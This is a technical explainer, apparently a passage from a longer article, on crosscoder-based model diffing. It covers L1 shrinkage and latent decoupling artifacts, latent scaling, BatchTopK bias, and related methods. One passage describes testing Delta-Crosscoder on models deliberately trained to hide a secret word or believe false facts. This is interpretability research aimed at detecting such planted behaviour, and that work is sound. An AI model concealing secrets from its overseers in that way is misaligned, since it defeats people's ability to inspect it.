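Minder and colleagues identify two ways this can happen, the first of which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with a contribution of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. A penalty weight of 1 shrinks these to 1.5 and 0, as it would in an ordinary L1 SAE, so the concept looks entirely new.

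In this example, the base contribution was only a fifth as large to begin with, which already puts the latent on the border of the chat-only range. But stronger base contributions can also end up in that range. With the chat contribution fixed at 2:

| Base contribution | Score without shrinkage | Base contribution after shrinkage | Score after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
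| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

So a concept that is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model still counts as chat-only. Penalising the joint length instead would shrink 2 and 0.4 to about 1.51 and 0.30, which keeps their ratio at five to one.

The second artifact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two latents for one shared concept. Suppose a shared latent fires at strength 3 and both of its directions have length 1. Its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each firing at strength 3, give the same reconstruction and have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, so splitting the concept does not increase the L1 loss.

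The wrong solution can even require one fewer latent. Suppose the base and chat models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. An accurate dictionary would have three latents for the concept: one for texts where both models use it, one for texts where only the base model does, and one for texts where only the chat model does. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent can cover all three cases with the same L1 penalty, leaving the third latent free to represent something else.

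BatchTopK instead limits how many latents can be active across a batch. Where both models use the concept, the accurate dictionary has one active latent and the split version has two, so splitting uses more of that limit. BatchTopK also has no penalty that pushes a useful direction towards zero.

### Testing the chat-only latents

To check whether a chat-only concept is really missing from the base model, Minder and colleagues fit the latent's chat direction to the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier that fits best:

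$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\|\beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's multiplier by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model, and near 1 if it is equally strong in both. For the concept with contributions of 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, the ratio is 0.4.

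To see why a latent fails, they fit it separately to two parts of the base activation, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error computed without that latent. If the concept appears in the error, shrinkage has removed it. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it, which indicates decoupling.

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layers of the two Gemma models, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and did the same for four other pairs of models. This table shows how many latents the score marked as belonging only to the further-trained model, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6:

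| Models compared | L1: marked | L1: failed | BatchTopK: marked | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

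Most of the concepts that chat training appeared to add under L1 were therefore already in the base model. In Gemma, the chat model also has larger activations than the base model, so the penalty may remove shared concepts from the base side more often. That might partly explain why the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones.

The latents that Anthropic found suspicious may be the same ones that fail this test. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that fired more often tended to show more shrinkage, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship.

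The number 134 isn't a reliable count of new concepts, though, because the count depends on how weak a concept must be in the base model to be considered absent. Under a stricter test that required both ratios to be below 0.2, the L1 crosscoder had 13 chat-specific latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301. With a limit of 0.4, they had 201 and 979. BatchTopK had more chat-specific latents at both limits, even though far fewer of its latents crossed the 0.9 threshold.

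A latent that passes may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish something learned in chat training from an old concept that the chat model uses in new situations.

### What the chat-specific latents do

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One fired when the user stated something false, and others fired on jokes, requests for a summary, or the requested length of an answer. A latent for personal questions fired almost four times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?".

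Several latents related to refusals, with different triggers. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding a latent for harmful requests. The model said it couldn't provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With a latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalisations instead. In both cases it then talked about making cheese, so the latents affected the start of the answer more than its outcome.

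In a broader test, the team put parts of the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations into the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero when the two match. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

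But ranking latents by the score $\Delta$ identified the important ones only with BatchTopK. The team split the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in each crosscoder into a top and a bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the team ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found useful latents, but ranking by $\Delta$ did not separate them from artifacts.

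Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct had at least as much effect as the part it captured. About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Copying the chat model's activations only at those markers worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

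### BatchTopK's preference for shared latents

BatchTopK has the opposite bias. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The shared latent reduces the total error more, by 1.2, so it takes the place in the limited set of active latents. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own limit. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed the test.

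The bias makes the two zeros in the table hard to interpret. Medical training may have added no new concepts to Gemma, or the crosscoder may have used its latents for what the two models share. Thirteen latents were specific to the medical model by the stricter test, even though none had a high enough score.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this is a serious problem when further training changes a model only slightly. They added a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the models, and reserved 80% of the dictionary for latents that can explain it. They tested the method on ten models with known changes, such as models trained to believe false facts or hide a secret word. It found latents that controlled the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. Explained variance was usually within one or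 two percentage points of the standard crosscoder's, so that metric would have given little reason to prefer either method.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) also reserves latents for each model. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving latents helped find more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives.

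They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, using a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and one that reserved some latents for each model. Both had an explained variance of 0.817, an interpretability score of 87.8%, and about 5% dead latents. Yet the standard crosscoder found a single broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. With 5% of latents reserved for each model, the second crosscoder also found narrower latents for topics such as Taiwan, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. It missed some of the narrower latents when they reserved 1% or 3%, and only the broad latent appeared with every seed.

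Reserving 5% of this dictionary gives each model 6,554 exclusive latents however similar the models are, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that an exclusive latent reflects how a model represents something, not whether the model knows it, so Llama may know the Party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's.

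Conclusions based on counts of exclusive latents therefore need care even with BatchTopK. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use a BatchTopK crosscoder to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, learn significantly fewer unique features than ordinary models. The crosscoder's design could also affect that comparison.

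### Training on the difference

Another approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda did this in *SAE on activation differences* (2025), partly because the line between shared and exclusive latents is blurry. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a follow-up post by members of Minder's team, reports that such an SAE closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

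This SAE was trained to reconstruct exactly what the test measures, so its better score is expected and doesn't show that the latents are right. Subtraction also discards information about the base model. A concept that rises from 0.4 to 2 and a new one with a strength of 1.6 both leave a difference of 1.6. Telling which one chat training added still requires looking at the base model, for example with latent scaling.

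If the aim is only to find out how behaviour changed, a simpler method may be enough. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model asked to describe behavioural differences did about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually described them more abstractly.

### Checks that need no known features

Several checks could have exposed the L1 error without knowledge of Gemma's true features. Latent scaling is the most direct, because it tests whether the supposedly missing concept is present in the base model's activations. It took about six hours per crosscoder on one GPU, while training a crosscoder took about ten hours on an older GPU.

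Searching for split concepts takes even less compute, since it needs only the dictionary. Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of chat-only latents with the base directions of base-only ones, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Such pairs are worth checking, but not all of them are errors. In about 60% of them, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the models may use the same direction for different purposes.

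Changing the type of sparsity at the same L0 cut the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134, which would also have raised doubts about them. Varying the L1 coefficient might have raised doubts too, because under the shrinkage rule, a larger penalty lets latents with a larger base contribution count as chat-only. With a chat contribution of 2, the largest base contribution that still counts as chat-only is 0.6 at a penalty weight of 0.5, 0.8 at a weight of 1, and 1.2 at a weight of 2. If the number of new concepts grows with the penalty, some of them are probably artifacts.

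Repeating the training with the same penalty is a weak check, because the penalty causes the error. When Minder and colleagues applied their test to the crosscoder from the 2024 replication, they found signs of both artifacts there too. Comparing reconstruction doesn't help much either. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance and the L1 one about 84%, a gap too small to suggest a twentyfold difference in chat-only latents.

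One can also train a crosscoder on two copies of the same model's activations. Any latent that appears exclusive to one copy is then false and would reveal decoupling. This wouldn't reveal shrinkage, because equal contributions shrink equally. To test for shrinkage, one could weaken a chosen direction to 40% of its strength in one copy and see whether its latent appears exclusive to the other.
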